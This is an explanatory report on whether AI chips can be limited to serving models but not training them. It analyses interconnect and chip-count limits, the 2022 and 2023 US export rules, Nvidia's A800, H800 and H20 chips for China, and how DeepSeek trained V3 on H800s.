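# Hardware that can serve AI models but not train them: inference-only chips and limits on the links between chips

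## How training and serving use hardware differently

Inference-only hardware can run finished AI models for users but cannot practically train large new ones. The idea applies mainly to large language models, which read and write text by computing with billions of learned numbers called weights. Training means setting the weights by computing on data, and its first and usually largest stage is pre-training. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to produce output without changing the weights. Companies use the same kinds of chips for both, chiefly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A government that wants to allow serving but restrict training therefore has to find some difference in how they use the hardware. The US tried this in its 2022 export rules with a threshold on the speed of the links between chips, and drafters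 of AI treaties have since proposed caps on how many chips an operator may join together.

Inspecting the operator's code instead would be difficult, because code, weights and training data are among an AI company's most closely guarded assets, and unreliable, because the operator can change the code after an inspection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how states in an agreement, such as the United States and China, could each show that their known chips are not carrying out a large training run. One of their proposals is to wire the chips so that such a run would be much slower, and to let the other side check the wiring through visits and security cameras. Inspectors would see cables and switches, but not algorithms, weights or data. Scher and Thiergart aim for a slowdown of about a hundredfold, which they think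 would be a strong deterrent, though they do not claim it would make large training runs impossible.

### One step of training

A training run consists of many nearly identical steps. Each begins with a batch of text split into tokens, each about the length of a short word. In the forward pass, the chips run the batch through the model's layers in order, and the model predicts every next token. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and compute, for every weight, the correction that would have improved the predictions. Together these corrections are called the gradient, which takes up about as much memory as the model because it has one value per weight. If many chips have each handled part of the batch, they then exchange their gradients and average them. Finally, the optimizer, a rule for turning gradients into changes, updates the weights.

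Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. To finish sooner, a developer puts more chips on each step. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, Scher and Thiergart use figures of 16 million tokens per batch and 6.2 seconds per step. The copies of the model had to exchange and average their gradients once per step.

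### Answering a request

Serving uses only the forward pass, in two phases called prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the user's prompt at once. They also store some intermediate results for each token at each layer, called the key-value cache (KV cache), to avoid recomputing them. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every new token the chips must read the weights and the cache from memory again. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, liken prefill to training because both handle many tokens in parallel and are often limited by the speed of arithmetic, whereas decode is limited by memory.

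Decode for a single user takes far more time to read memory than to do arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 140 GB. Nvidia specifies that its current Rubin GPU reads memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, so one pass over the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. Each token requires a multiplication and an addition per weight, which take about 0.035 milliseconds at the chip's 16-bit speed of 4,000 trillion operations per second. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by answering many users together, so that they share each read of the weights. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) puts the number of simultaneous requests needed to make full use of the memory at tens to hundreds. The Rubin figures imply roughly 200, not counting the time needed to read the caches.

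In *SPAD*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2025) simulated how reducing a chip's memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed would affect prefill and decode. They started from Nvidia's H100, running a model of 176 billion weights on sequences of 1,024 tokens. With 40 percent less memory bandwidth, prefill took only 17 percent longer. With half the arithmetic speed, decode took only 22 percent longer. Other models and longer texts would shift these numbers, but the pattern matters for regulation. A chip with half the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth could still write answers at a good speed, while a training step limited by arithmetic would take about twice as long. However, prefill needs the same arithmetic as training, so a rule that limited arithmetic speed would also make users with long prompts wait longer.

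### What each must hold in memory

Training also needs far more memory than serving. The usual count comes from Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, and assumes 16-bit weights and the common optimizer Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. Applied to a model of 70 billion weights it gives:

| Held in memory | Bytes per weight | 70-billion-weight model | Serving | Training |
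|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB | yes | yes |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB | no | yes |
| Optimizer: 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 280 GB | no | yes |
| Optimizer: average of past gradients | 4 | 280 GB | no | yes |
| Optimizer: average of their squares | 4 | 280 GB | no | yes |
| Total | | | 140 GB | 1,120 GB |

On H100s with 80 GB each, the weights alone fit on two chips, but the full training state needs fourteen. The factor of eight depends on which copies are included. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights, which gives 12 bytes per weight, or 840 GB. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) adds a 32-bit copy of the gradients, which gives 20 bytes per weight and would make 1,400 GB.

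Training and serving also need working memory. A server must hold the KV cache, which grows with every token of every open conversation. During training, the chips keep the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that a model with only 1.5 billion weights needs about 60 GB for activations, compared with 3 GB for the weights. A developer can cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB by discarding most activations and recomputing them when needed, but this requires a third more computation.

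Limited memory is not a reliable barrier to training, though. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed how to split the training state across many chips, so that each of 64 chips holds one sixty-fourth of it, and *MegaTrain* reports training models of more than 100 billion weights on a single GPU. But a single chip is too slow for a large run, because pre-training that takes 10,000 chips a month would take one chip more than 800 years.

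### Four ways to divide the work

Developers have four main ways of spreading a model over many chips, and they put very different loads on the network.

Data parallelism gives each chip, or each group of chips, a complete copy of the model and its own share of the batch. Once per step, the copies exchange gradients in an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every copy with the same average. Each copy moves 2 × (N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, where N is the number of copies (Amer, Karim and colleagues, 2026, *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models*). With many copies of the 70-billion-weight model, each copy moves nearly 280 GB per step.

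Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across several chips. Each chip computes only part of the layer's result, so the chips must exchange and combine activations before they can continue. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) counts four of these exchanges, called all-reduces, per layer, so a model of 100 layers would stop to combine results 400 times per batch. Because the exchanges are so frequent, engineers typically keep tensor parallelism inside one server, as *WLB-LLM* (2025) notes. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it across two servers with a model of 40 billion weights, each chip ran at less than 5 percent of its peak speed.

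Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers into consecutive stages and puts each stage on different chips. Each stage sends its activations to the next one and receives the matching gradients back during the backward pass. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of each message as B × T × d × s, where B is the number of sequences in the batch, T is the number of tokens in each sequence, d is the number of values that represent one token between layers, and s is the number of bytes per value. Llama 3.1 405B represents a token with 16,384 values, or about 33 KB at 16 bits. In much of its training, one copy of the model handled 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, so about 4.3 GB crossed each boundary between stages in each direction. A full set of gradients for the same model is 810 GB. Of the methods that large runs already use, pipeline parallelism therefore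 puts the least load on the network, and a limit on links that stops data parallelism may not stop it. Its drawback is that chips sit idle while they wait for work from other stages.

Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. The experts are the many alternative blocks in some of the model's layers (256 in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model), and each token passes through only a few of them. *Piper* (2026) describes the two exchanges between chips that each of these layers needs in the forward pass. The first sends each token's activations to the chips that hold its experts, and the second brings the results back. Any chip may have to send data to any other.

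Large training runs nest these methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes tensor parallelism as the innermost layer, followed by a method for splitting long texts, then pipeline parallelism, with data parallelism outermost. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one complete copy of the 405-billion-weight model occupied 128 H100s for most of pre-training. The most frequent exchanges were between neighboring chips, and gradients travelled between the groups of 128.

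### Scale-up and scale-out networks

The physical network is nested in the same way. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) distinguishes a scale-up network, which tightly couples a set of chips, from a scale-out network, which joins those sets into a cluster. The scale-up set may be one server, one rack or, at Google, many racks.

| Chip | Chips in one scale-up network | Scale-up speed per chip | Scale-out speed per chip |
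|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 8 | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 72 | 3,000 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Google TPU 8t | 9,600 | 2,400 GB/s | 50 GB/s |

The H100 figures are the ones Zhang and colleagues use, and the Rubin figures are Nvidia's own. For the TPU 8t, Google's current training chip, ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives 19.2 terabits and 400 gigabits per second, converted to bytes in the table. Some figures count traffic in both directions and others in only one, so the ratios between columns are rough. Even so, a chip exchanges data with its near neighbors several times faster than with the rest of the building, and often more than ten times faster.

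Scale-out links are still very fast by ordinary standards, and training needs that speed. Siman-Tov and Singh call the training of foundation models (large general-purpose models) "heavily network-bound". The traffic comes in millisecond bursts as all the chips send at once, and one slow machine can hold up the entire cluster. Google's new scale-out network connects 134,000 training chips.

### Inside a copy and between copies

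Serving large models requires fast links between chips, so a rule that slowed every link would damage serving badly. Ma and Patterson write that before large language models, inference in data centers usually ran on one chip, while training needed a supercomputer. Today's models are too big for one chip, and operators use tensor and expert parallelism to serve them as well as to train them. Decode constantly sends small messages, so delay limits it more than the volume of data does. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes the layout of Google's TPU 8i, a chip built for serving. The layout joins up to 1,152 chips and, in a group of 1,024, reduces the most hops a message can need from 16 to seven. According to Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Google also doubled the speed of the chip's links to 19.2 terabits per second, the same figure that ITPro gives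 for the training chip.

The usable difference between training and serving is in how much complete copies of a model need to communicate with each other. Suppose an operator runs a hundred copies to answer questions from the public. Each copy answers its own questions independently of the others. The weights don't change during serving, so the copies stay identical without any contact. The operator could put each one in a different city with a modest internet connection, and users would hardly notice.

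Now suppose the same hundred copies are in training. Each sees different text and computes different corrections to the weights, called gradients. If the copies never exchanged gradients, their weights would diverge, and the developer would end up with a hundred different models, each trained on a hundredth of the data. Averaging the gradients combines the copies into one training run, and ordinary methods do this at every step. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) bases its case on this contrast. It accepts that both training and serving involve heavy traffic within groups of dozens or low hundreds of chips. Beyond such a group, a serving copy only needs to receive and send tokens, which are many orders of magnitude less data than gradients. The paper notes an exception for reinforcement learning, a later form of training in which most of the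 computing is itself inference.

Serving does not always divide into self-sufficient copies. Several production systems run prefill and decode on separate machines because the two phases suit different hardware or settings, so the KV cache has to move from one machine to the other. The cache contains many numbers for each token at each layer, which makes it much larger than the text. *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) points out that the transfer overhead depends on the layout and speed of the network. Under a strict cap on traffic between groups, an operator would have to place both kinds of machine in the same group or run both phases on the same machines.

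### What a rule can limit

A rule can limit the chip, the links between chips, or the number of chips joined together, and Scher and Thiergart discuss all three. Limits on the chip would either rely on the imbalance between arithmetic and memory or build in some restriction that makes the chip useful only for inference. Commercially specialized chips are not this restricted. Vahdat stresses that Google's training chip and its serving chip can each run various workloads.

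Limits on links rely on a difference between training and serving, which is that copies of a model must exchange much more data during training. The proposals sort chips into pods, which are small groups with fast links inside and slow links to everything outside. The inter-pod limit is the cap on the data rate into and out of a pod. Operators and inspectors can add these limits to chips already in use, which they can't do with a change in chip design, but they can also remove the limits later.

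A limit on the number of chips works by making training take longer. The run that took 10,000 chips a month would take a pod of 100 more than eight years, even if the pod wasted no computing time. But capping the size of each site may achieve little unless the links between sites are also controlled. Scher and Thiergart warn that several distant sites of, say, 5,000 chips each could train one large model together. Capping the links between pods also does little if the pods are very large. Google's 9,600 training chips in a single scale-up network could exchange all their gradients among themselves, so a limit on links to other pods would hardly slow a run that fits within that network.

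## The 2022 US interconnect threshold, the A800 and H800, and DeepSeek-V3

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, used two tests to decide which chips needed a license, one of which was the speed of a chip's links. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower links but the same arithmetic speed. The bureau dropped the link test a year later. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a leading model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 of the modified chips.

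### The two-part test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added an entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, to the list of goods under export control. A chip fell under the entry only if it reached both of these thresholds:

- Links: the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more, adding together both directions and all inputs and outputs, but leaving out traffic to its memory.
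- Processing: the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by the number of bits puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. If a chip offered several precisions, the highest product counted. Exporters had to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertised for ordinary (dense) matrices, and could ignore the higher speeds that some chips reach on matrices with many zeros.

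The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, only just met both thresholds. Nvidia specifies 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the calculation is:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is 4 percent above the threshold. The A100 also has 12 NVLink connections, which join it to the other chips in its server. They carry 50 GB/s each, or exactly 600 GB/s together, and the connection to the host computer adds about 64 GB/s. Both thresholds are so close to the A100's figures that the bureau probably chose them with that chip in mind. The newer H100 was far above both, with 989 × 16 = 15,824 for processing and 900 GB/s for NVLink alone.

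In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told exporters that the restrictions applied only to chips that were both very fast and able to send information to other chips very quickly. Kendler said the government had kept the measures narrow to disrupt commerce as little as possible. However, the bureau would review most license applications with a presumption of denial.

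The rule's stated aim was to hold back China's supercomputers and military AI, but its link test tended to favor inference chips. Supercomputers and large training runs need thousands of chips to work as one, so a fast chip with slow links looks less dangerous than one with fast links. The rule also did not count traffic to memory, so it put no limit on memory bandwidth, which largely determines how fast a chip can generate answers.

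### The A800 and H800

Because the rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, a manufacturer could avoid it by staying below either one. Nvidia kept its chips' arithmetic performance unchanged and cut their NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB/s. The A800 became public in November 2022, a month after the rule, and the H800 followed in March 2023.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
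| Became public | May 2020 | November 2022 | March 2022 | March 2023 |
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Processing score (speed × 16 bits) | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| NVLink speed, both directions | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| NVLink bytes per thousand operations | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Reached both 2022 thresholds | yes | no | yes | no |

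The H800's connection to its host computer adds about 128 GB/s, which brings its total to 528 GB/s, still under the limit.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by DeepSeek's engineers, confirms that the H800 has 400 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, compared with the H100's 900 GB/s. It also reports training speeds both in operations per second and as a share of the chip's 16-bit peak, which together imply a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, the same as the H100's. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. The H800 kept the H100's 80 GB of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

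A Chinese company could therefore legally buy a chip with a processing score more than three times the rule's threshold. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* notes that the 2022 restrictions never limited the performance of the processors themselves, and that Intel adapted its Gaudi 2 chip for China in a similar way.

### The tests that replaced it in October 2023

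The bureau announced the end of the link test on October 17, 2023. Its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), attributes the change to public comments, recent developments in technology and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. In the new rule, the bureau wrote that it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). An explainer by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, connects the change to Nvidia, which had designed its chips for China around the link test.

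In one reply to public comments, printed with the new rule, the bureau says 3A090 retains the transfer-rate test. This appears to be a mistake, because the entry's new text contains no such test.

Two measures of the chip itself took its place. The first, total processing performance (TPP), is almost the same as the old processing score but has a fuller definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

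MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as datasheets do. The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is again 4,992.

The second measure is new:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

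The applicable die area is the area of the processor silicon, provided it uses modern (non-planar) transistors. As CSET explains, the on-chip caches count toward the area, but separate stacks of memory do not. For chips that companies design or market for data centers, the limits were:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | License, normally denied |
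| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, normally denied |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice, with a 25-day review |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice, with a 25-day review |

Chips for other markets, such as gaming, needed advance notice if their TPP was 4,800 or more and were otherwise free of the entry.

The bureau added the density test to stop buyers from replacing each restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a manufacturer divided the H100's die of about 814 square millimeters into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,956, which is under 4,800. But each would have the same density as the H100, 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4, and so would still need a license. To get below 5.92, the manufacturer would have to spread each chip's circuits over at least 668 square millimeters instead of 204, and even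 then exporting the chip would require advance notice.

Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090. The last three have no NVLink, so the old link test could not have covered them. Most of the rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls on its fastest data-center chips applied immediately (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, 2023). By then the H800 had been public for about seven months. Fortune (2023), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that $5 billion in Chinese orders was at risk. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits.

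### How DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s

The 2023 rule stopped new sales of the H800 but did not affect the chips already in China. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights that uses 37 billion of them for each token. In the company's own tests, the model performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time.

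DeepSeek used 256 servers with eight H800s each. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

In DeepSeek's cluster, NVLink connected the chips within each server. Its 400 GB/s is the total for both directions, so a chip could send at 200 GB/s, and Zhao and colleagues achieved about 160 GB/s. The servers were connected by InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers. Each chip had its own InfiniBand card, which could carry 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, in each direction.

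DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. A full set of experts therefore occupied 1,024 chips (16 × 64), and the cluster held two sets.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips, so it depends more than any other method on fast links inside the server. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it in training because it was inefficient at the H800's reduced NVLink speed. Without it, the engineers had to save memory in other ways. They discarded some intermediate results and recomputed them during the backward pass, stored many of the others at 8 bits, and kept the optimizer's two running averages at 16 bits instead of the usual 32.

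In each layer with experts, DeepSeek-V3 sends a token to eight of the 256 experts. If those eight were in different servers, the sending chip would have to transmit the token over InfiniBand eight times, so DeepSeek capped the number of servers at four. For each server, the software adds the scores of the two experts that best suit the token, then picks the eight experts from the four servers with the highest sums. The token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside. Sending tokens to the experts at 8 bits instead of 16 halved that traffic again, though the results came back at 16 bits.

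**Overlapping communication with computation.** Even so, exchanging tokens between servers would have taken about as long as the computation, so chips that did one after the other would have spent roughly half their time waiting. DeepSeek used a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the forward pass of one small group of sequences with the backward pass of another. A chip computes for one group while the other group's data is being sent. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, all of the expert and pipeline traffic can overlap with computation in this way.

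DualPipe also feeds work into the pipeline from both ends, which reduces the time that chips sit idle while they wait for other stages. With a common older schedule, the idle time is

(PP − 1) × (F + B)

where PP is the number of pipeline stages, and F and B are the times for one forward and one backward chunk of work. With DualPipe it is

(PP/2 − 1) × (F&B + B − 3W)

where F&B is the time for an overlapped pair of chunks, and W is the time for the part of the backward chunk that computes the corrections to the weights. For 16 stages, the first factor falls from 15 to 7. In exchange, every chip has to hold two copies of its share of the weights.

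The H800 does its computing in 132 blocks called streaming multiprocessors. DeepSeek reserved 20 of them, or 15 percent, for communication. These 20 sent and received tokens, passed them between InfiniBand and NVLink, and added up the experts' results, while their matrix-multiplication circuits went almost unused. In its technical report, DeepSeek asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for these jobs.

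### Total computation and utilization

A common estimate for training is six operations per active weight per token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This leaves out most of the computation that compares each token with earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion operations per token, which gives a total of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the same year, took about ten times as much compute.

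Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.59 billion GPU-seconds. The higher total therefore works out to 386 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 39 percent of the 16-bit peak, and the lower total gives 35 percent. Zhao and colleagues report measuring 385 trillion operations per second, or 38.9 percent, so the published figures agree.

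Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B on as many as 16,000 H100s, with NVLink at full speed. DeepSeek's utilization was similar when measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, but just under 20 percent against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication at 8 bits, while Meta trained at 16 bits. The models also differ, since Meta's has no experts and so none of the traffic they cause. The comparison shows that an H800 cluster could do about as much useful work per chip as a good H100 cluster, but not how much DeepSeek would have gained from H100s.

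### What the slower links cost

No one has published results from the same training run on H100s, so the effect of the slower links can only be estimated. A rough upper estimate comes from assuming that they caused all the communication losses DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processors, or 15 percent, for communication. Zhao and colleagues measured a training step of 19.9 seconds, of which 2.1 seconds, or about 10 percent, was idle time in the pipeline. Without either loss, and if speed had risen in proportion, pre-training would have taken about 41 days instead of 54. On this estimate, the slower links made the run about 30 percent longer. The hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart aim for would have lengthened a 54-day run to almost 15 years.

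The true slowdown was probably well below 30 percent, because the worst bottleneck was in the InfiniBand links between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed. Traffic over those links could have taken as long as the computing. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight InfiniBand cards per server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but the cards provide 50 GB/s per chip, which is also normal for H100 clusters. A developer training the same model on H100s would have faced the same bottleneck and had good reason to limit routing and overlap communication in the same way.

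NVLink, by contrast, had spare capacity for this traffic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates that in the time InfiniBand needed to bring a token to a server, NVLink could deliver it to an average of 3.2 experts there. Only two per server were needed on average, because each token's eight experts were spread over four servers. DeepSeek's engineers directly attribute only one change to the slower NVLink, the loss of tensor parallelism, which they found ways to manage without.

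This is weak evidence about link limits in general. Nvidia had cut NVLink's speed by a factor of only 2.25, and the network between servers was as fast as usual. DeepSeek also designed the model around the hardware, so a developer with a less suitable design might have lost more. The training run was also fairly small. Zhao and colleagues found almost identical training speeds on two networks, but the networks differed in layout, not link speed. None of this shows what would happen under the much stricter limits in some treaty proposals.

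The number of chips may have held DeepSeek back more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000. They don't say which rules they mean. At the same efficiency, 16,384 H800s would have finished pre-training in about a week.

### Was the threshold a bad idea or badly set?

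One argument for the 2022 rule is that it made training more expensive in ways that GPU-hours don't measure. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own training framework and communication software, and in places they used low-level instructions to control the chip more closely. The widely quoted $5.6 million cost covers only the final training run, at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and leaves out earlier research and experiments. Other companies may not have had engineers who could do the same work. But most of it only has to be done once, and DeepSeek has since published its communication library, DeepEP, for others to use. Since much of the software dealt with traffic between servers, the company might also have written it for H100s.

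Defenders can also argue that the bureau gave up too early. A fixed limit becomes stricter as chips get faster. The A100 had 1.9 bytes of NVLink capacity for every thousand operations, while the H800 had 0.4. Nvidia's current Rubin GPU performs 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so with links held below 600 GB/s it would have less than 0.15. Its scale-up links run at five or more times that limit, so a version for China would have lost most of their speed. Training on such chips might have been much harder than on H800s, but this was never tried because the bureau dropped the test after a year.

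One argument against the rule is that it restricted only chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic and link speed. A chip with links below 600 GB/s could have any amount of computing power, so each new generation could bring China a large increase. Another is that Nvidia had a compliant chip within weeks, and buyers could train on it without modifying it or breaking any rule. More than a year before DeepSeek published its results, the bureau had concluded that such chips were nearly as good for training as the restricted ones. DeepSeek's results support that conclusion.

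A lower threshold would have slowed training more, but it would also have harmed serving. The rule counted the total bandwidth of a chip's links, both within a server and between servers. DeepSeek's InfiniBand cards carried about 100 GB/s per chip, counting both directions. To slow that traffic, the bureau would have had to set the limit below 100 GB/s, which would have left almost nothing for NVLink. Companies serve large models on groups of closely linked chips, so users would have gotten slower responses.

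Zhao and colleagues calculate how link speed limits serving for a version of DeepSeek-V3 with one expert on each chip, assuming that every chip handles 32 tokens at a time and communication is the only limit. Each user would receive at most 67 tokens per second with links of 50 GB/s, and at most about 1,200 with links of 900 GB/s in each direction. Real systems are slower than these theoretical maximums, but the difference gives an idea of how much a limit low enough to obstruct training could also slow down answers.

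## From the H20 to the 2026 rules: exporting chips suited to inference

The H20 followed the A800 and H800 as Nvidia's chip for China, and was the first of the three that suited serving models much better than training them. Nvidia designed it to fit the October 2023 rule, which limited a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory bandwidth or its links to other chips. Chinese companies bought H20s in large numbers from early 2024 until April 2025, when the US government began to require a license. Those sales are the closest thing so far to a real trial of exporting inference hardware. Since January 2026, the government has been willing to license the much faster H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed.

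### What Nvidia cut and what it kept

| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3,350 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| NVLink speed, both directions | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory bytes per thousand operations | 3.4 | 3.4 | 27 | 4.9 |
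| NVLink bytes per thousand operations | 0.9 | 0.4 | 6.1 | 0.9 |

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold at which exports could require advance notice. Nvidia also kept the H100's large die, so the H20's performance density is about 2.9, under the limit of 3.2 for slower chips. The chip therefore needed neither a license nor advance notice.

The 2023 rules dropped the 2022 test of link speed, so Nvidia had no reason to slow the H20's links and restored the full 900 GB/s. Even the 2022 rule would have allowed fast links on a chip with such slow arithmetic. But under the 2023 rules, Nvidia could no longer export a chip with fast arithmetic by slowing its links.

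### How well the H20 serves

A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits takes up 140 GB and can be split across two chips. Two H20s can read all the weights in 17.5 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 57 tokens per second. Two H100s take 20.9 milliseconds, which lowers the limit to about 48. The H20s also have 52 GB left over for the KV caches of open conversations, compared with 20 GB on the H100s.

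The H20 loses this lead when many users share each read of the weights. The arithmetic takes as long as the read at about 37 simultaneous requests on an H20 (148 ÷ 4.0) and about 295 on an H100 (989 ÷ 3.35). A busy H100 server with short conversations therefore produces far more tokens in total than a busy H20 server. Long conversations favor the H20 again because the chips read each user's cache separately, which depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

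The H20 is weakest at processing prompts. A prompt of 10,000 tokens needs about 1.4 quadrillion operations on this model, which would take two H100s at least 0.7 seconds and two H20s at least 4.7 seconds. Users would notice the extra delay when submitting a long document or a large body of code, but not when asking a short question.

Reuters reported in February 2025 that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders after DeepSeek's models became popular. The companies needed chips to run those models for customers, which is the kind of work the H20 suits.

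### What it costs to train on H20s

An H100's peak speed is 6.7 times an H20's (989 ÷ 148). DeepSeek-V3's 54 days of pre-training would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s at the same utilization. This slowdown is a real obstacle, but far smaller than Scher and Thiergart's hundredfold slowdown.

A developer can avoid the delay by buying more chips. The estimate below is for a cluster equal to 2,048 H100s. It uses an H20 price of $12,000 to $15,000, as Reuters reported for early 2024, and a typical H100 price of $25,000 to $30,000. The power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts per H100 and 400 watts per H20.

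| | H100s at 40% utilization | H20s at 40% | H20s at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 2,048 | 13,700 | 9,100 |
| Price of the chips | $51–61 million | $164–205 million | $109–137 million |
| Power of the chips | 1.4 MW | 5.5 MW | 3.6 MW |

The last column is assumed, not measured. An H20 has about seven times as much link capacity and eight times as much memory bandwidth per operation as an H100, so it should spend less of its time waiting for data. But a run on 9,000 chips is harder to divide up and keep going than one on 2,000. The true cost of the chips was probably two to three times that of H100s, plus the cost of more servers, switches and buildings.

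For writing answers, by contrast, the H20 gave a buyer about 20 percent more memory bandwidth than an H100, for roughly half the price. The 2023 rule thus made Chinese training two or three times more expensive while leaving an important part of serving cheap. Nobody has publicly shown a way to restore the H20's missing arithmetic speed, so this limit is harder to undo than a limit on cables. But the rule did not cap the number of chips. In mid-2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year, according to the Financial Times. A million H20s have the combined arithmetic speed of 150,000 H100s, nine times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

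### The license requirement of April 2025 and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to export the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice, and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase orders it could no longer use.

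This was a new kind of control because it restricted finished chips for the features that make them good at serving models. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule had limited memory bandwidth. In December 2024 the bureau had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips, but only as a separate product.

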